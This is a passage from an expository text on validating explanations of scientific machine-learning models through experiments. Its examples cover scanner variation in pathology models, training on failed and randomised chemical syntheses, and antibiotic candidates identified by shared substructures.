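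Predictions changed much less in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), which compared models' grades for the same prostate slides on three scanners. Agreement was measured with a score that penalises large disagreements more heavily and equals 1 when all grades match. It averaged 0.94 to 0.96 for a model built for the task and 0.87 to 0.93 for two models based on UNI and Virchow2. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the rest differed by one step. This may be partly because grades are coarse, so a small shift in the underlying score often leaves the grade unchanged.

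Thiringer et al. and Carloni et al. measured embeddings and predictions, but not explanations. A classifier could give the same answer on two scanners while relying on cell nuclei in one image and the colour of the surrounding tissue in the other. *SCORPION* (2025) describes a dataset that researchers could use to check for this. It contains 480 sets of five images, made by scanning 48 slides on five machines, aligning the scans with software and cutting ten matching regions from each slide. A researcher could compute a heatmap for each image in a set and see whether all five highlight the same cells.

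### How regular the scanner's effect is

If a scanner shifted the features of every image by the same amount, researchers could measure that shift once and subtract it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives some evidence of such a shift. For slides with one type of staining, a plot of H-Optimus-0's features had a similar shape for every scanner but a different position, as if each scanner had added a nearly constant amount.

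Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, found that the shift also depends on the slide. They used the *SCORPION* scans to learn how a scanner changes a region's embedding, given the embeddings of other regions on the same slide. Their correction reduced the average distance between embeddings from different scanners by only 16% to 39%. It worked less well when they replaced the other regions with unrelated ones from the same scanner, so a single correction for each scanner would leave more of the artifact behind.

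Researchers can also change one property of the instrument at a time. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* describes standardising a scanner's colours by scanning a slide whose true colours are known from a spectrophotometer, which measures light at each wavelength. If a model's predictions still differed between two scanners after this correction, the cause would probably be something other than colour, such as sharpness or file compression.

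Rescanning cannot reveal an artifact already in the slide. A feature that looks the same on all five scanners may still come from how the laboratory stained the tissue, because all five images show the same stained tissue. To test the staining, researchers would have to cut neighbouring slices from one tumour and send them to different laboratories for staining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images that vary in both stain and scanner to try to train models to ignore these differences.

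### Learning from failed syntheses

Chemists make their specimens, so they can change them more freely than doctors can. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College published a study of vanadium selenites, crystals made by heating vanadium and selenium compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule. Journals mostly report the recipes that work. A model trained only on those recipes could fit its data perfectly by always predicting success, and would learn nothing about what makes a reaction fail.

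According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team therefore compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of its laboratory notebooks. Many were failures that nobody had digitised. It then trained a model to predict a reaction's outcome from the ingredients and conditions, and used the model to recommend recipes for amines the team had not tried before.

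ChemistryViews reports that the recommended reactions succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The success rate did not depend on how closely a new amine resembled the familiar ones, which is some evidence that the model did more than match each new amine to the most similar familiar one.

Raccuglia and colleagues also wanted to know what the model had learned, so they approximated it with a decision tree, a series of simple branching questions about the ingredients and conditions. They used the branches to form hypotheses about which conditions suit which kinds of amine. Raber's *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* describes the result as human learning as well as machine learning.

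The 89% figure measures how well the model's recommendations worked, not whether the rules in the tree are correct. Each recipe sets several conditions at once, so it can work even if the tree gives the wrong reason. Suppose a branch implies that small amines need longer heating. A chemist could test this by heating identical mixtures for different lengths of time, then repeating the series with a larger amine. If the branch is right, the extra time should help the small amine more.

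### Randomising what chemists chose

Even with the failures included, the data had another selection effect, because chemists had chosen which reactions to try. Jia, Lynch and colleagues examined those choices in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019). Several of them had also worked on the 2016 study, and *After the Paper* presents both studies as part of their effort to understand chemical synthesis with machine learning.

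A public database of crystal structures contained 5,010 metal oxides made with amines. Of the 415 amines used, 70 (17%) accounted for 79% of the structures. The popular amines might form crystals more readily, or chemists might keep using what others have used. It is impossible to tell which from published structures, much as Jablonka could not tell from published materials whether good results came from a research group's skill or its choice of ingredients.

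Jia and colleagues chose 55 amines that were all easy to buy: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that were not in the database. Popular and unpopular amines cost about the same. They planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random but favouring values near those in the literature, and carried out 548 in total. They counted a reaction as a success only if it produced crystals good enough for the database.

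| Amines | Number tested | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 27 | 17 (63%) |
| Unpopular or absent from the database | 28 | 21 (75%) |

The popular amines did slightly worse, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). With so few amines, the experiment can't exclude a modest advantage for the popular ones, perhaps of ten percentage points, but that would be far too small to explain why a sixth of the amines account for four fifths of the structures. A larger gap in the argument is that the experiments were on vanadium borates, while the database covers many kinds of metal oxide, so some amines may have become popular because they work well with other metals.

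The team then tested whether chemists' habits affect what a model learns. They trained one model on 467 reactions that students in the laboratory had chosen, almost always at the same acidity (pH 8), and another on 370 of the random reactions. Both training sets contained the same 37 amines. The team tested both models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

| Training data | Reactions | Accuracy | AUC | Successful reactions found |
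|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by chemists | 467 | 69% | 0.64 | 46% |
| Chosen at random | 370 | 79% | 0.80 | 85% |

The comparison favours the second model, because Jia and colleagues also chose the test conditions at random. A test of reactions that chemists would normally try might have given a different result. But the untried conditions are the ones that matter to anyone looking for new materials.

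The researchers also compared what the two models relied on. Some properties of an amine, such as whether it contains a ring, can influence a model indirectly through other inputs that carry the same information. When the researchers obscured six such inputs, the model trained on random reactions became less accurate, but the model trained on chemists' choices did not. A scientist with only the second model might have concluded that those properties don't matter. Both training sets contained the same amines, so the difference came from which reactions the chemists had run. This is unusually direct evidence that how people collect data can hide a feature from a model explanation as well as add a false one.

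Finally, Jia and colleagues ran 100 more syntheses that only one of the two models predicted would succeed, ten per model for each amine where it made such predictions. For two amines, both models made such predictions, and the model trained on chemists' choices did better, with 16 of 20 syntheses succeeding compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one synthesis worked for each amine. Training on chemists' choices had made the model predict failure too often under unfamiliar conditions, but had not made it worse in every case.

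Other chemists have not widely adopted the practice of recording failures. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (2026) says that reaction datasets still systematically omit failed attempts, along with details such as how reagents were purified or mixed. It warns that models with high benchmark scores often fail in the laboratory because results depend on unrecorded conditions.

### Antibiotics that share a substructure

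In 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used explanations to choose which drug candidates to test. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and looked for the part of each promising molecule that accounted for its high score. They called these parts rationales, and treated molecules that shared one as a possible new class of antibiotic.

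| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Compounds tested to train the networks | 39,312 |
| Compounds the networks scored | 12,076,365 |
| Compounds the team then tested in the laboratory | 283 |
| Structural classes that the team took forward to infected mice | 1 |

Compounds that worked against the bacteria were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales. The class the team pursued was active against strains resistant to the antibiotic methicillin and reduced the number of bacteria in mice with skin and thigh infections.

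These results are stronger evidence for the predictions than for the rationales. If the networks had found active compounds for reasons unrelated to the rationales, the compounds would still have killed the bacteria. The predicted classes did contain a higher proportion of active compounds, which supports the rationales, since selecting molecules by an irrelevant fragment should not yield better candidates. But a fragment can identify a family of molecules without being the part that kills the bacteria, just as random numbers identified the additives in the palladium reactions. Molecules that share a ring are often also similar in size and in how easily they enter a cell.

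Chemists can test whether the proposed substructure is responsible for a compound's activity by making close relatives of the compound. In some they would alter the substructure and leave the rest alone, and in others they would keep the substructure and alter the rest. If the substructure is responsible, the first group should lose its activity and the second should mostly keep it.

The mouse experiments address a different concern, that a compound's apparent activity could be an artifact of the original screen. A compound that interferes with the measurement of bacterial growth could look active in both the training data and the follow-up if they use the same method, but it would be unlikely to clear bacteria from an infected animal.

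A 2025 study by Denise Catacutan, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested a proposed mechanism more directly. They had discovered enterololin, an antibiotic that acts on a narrow group of gut bacteria. DiffDock, a model of how small molecules fit against proteins, predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a set of proteins that bacteria use to move other proteins towards their outer membrane. The researchers grew drug-resistant bacteria and found mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also reduced the bacteria's supply of these proteins and measured which genes responded to the drug, and both results pointed to the same transport system.

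The experiments supported the proposed mechanism, and the mutations are especially good evidence because nobody chose where they would occur. However, the hypothesis came from DiffDock, which was designed to propose where a molecule binds, and not from an explanation of the classifier that predicts which compounds kill bacteria. Its success is therefore little evidence of how often such explanations identify a mechanism.

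Neither result means patients will get a new drug. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) write in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of candidates in traditional drug development fail before human trials or in their first phase, because of toxicity or lack of effect. A compound can fail for those reasons even if the explanation of how it kills bacteria is correct.

### Features that researchers cannot change alone

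An experiment on a feature is easiest to interpret when nothing else changes with the feature, but this is often impossible. In the iris photographs, for example, mascara darkened any eyelashes that crossed the iris. It could also make the lashes easier for software to detect, and the software then excluded a larger area from the analysis. Kuehlkamp and colleagues gave a network only the outline of the excluded area, and it was about as accurate as networks that saw the iris. Removing mascara can therefore change both the picture and the outline, and if the prediction changed, researchers would not know which of the two the network had used. They could find out by applying the same outline to the photographs with and without mascara.

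Rubbing off eyeliner can also redden the eyelid. If the haemoglobin classifier responds to redness, its prediction might change for that reason alone. A sensible control would be to ask women without makeup to wipe their eyelids in the same way and photograph them before and after. An experiment that treats anaemia needs a similar comparison with people whose haemoglobin has not changed, photographed over the same period.

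Ethics rules out many experiments on the feature when they involve embryos or patients. An embryologist can't damage the outer layer of a healthy embryo to see whether it still implants, and each embryo can be transferred only once. Experiments on the instrument are often still possible. For example, staff could photograph an embryo on two microscopes if this adds little time outside the incubator. When two embryos from the same patient look equally promising to the embryologist but differ in the feature the model uses, a trial could choose at random which one to transfer first. The two embryos would also differ in other ways, so the trial would need many patients to show that the feature predicts implantation, and it would not prove that the feature causes implantation.

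The slurred wave in the electrocardiogram presents the same contrast. Drugs that slow the heart's electrical signals could be dangerous and would change much more than the end of one spike. But a hospital can test the recording filter without risk to the patient, by storing the unfiltered signal and applying light and heavy smoothing to the same heartbeats. If heavy smoothing produces the slur in people whose lightly smoothed recordings lack it, the filter could explain at least some of the association with sudden death.

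The work required for physical experiments limits how many features researchers can test. Thiringer and colleagues needed 1,920 scans to compare five machines, and Jia and colleagues ran more than 700 reactions to study one family of materials. A model may rely on hundreds of features, so researchers have to choose a few to test. If they choose the ones that look most biological, as did the expert who selected attributes for the panel on eyes and chests, they won't test the artifacts that nobody suspects.
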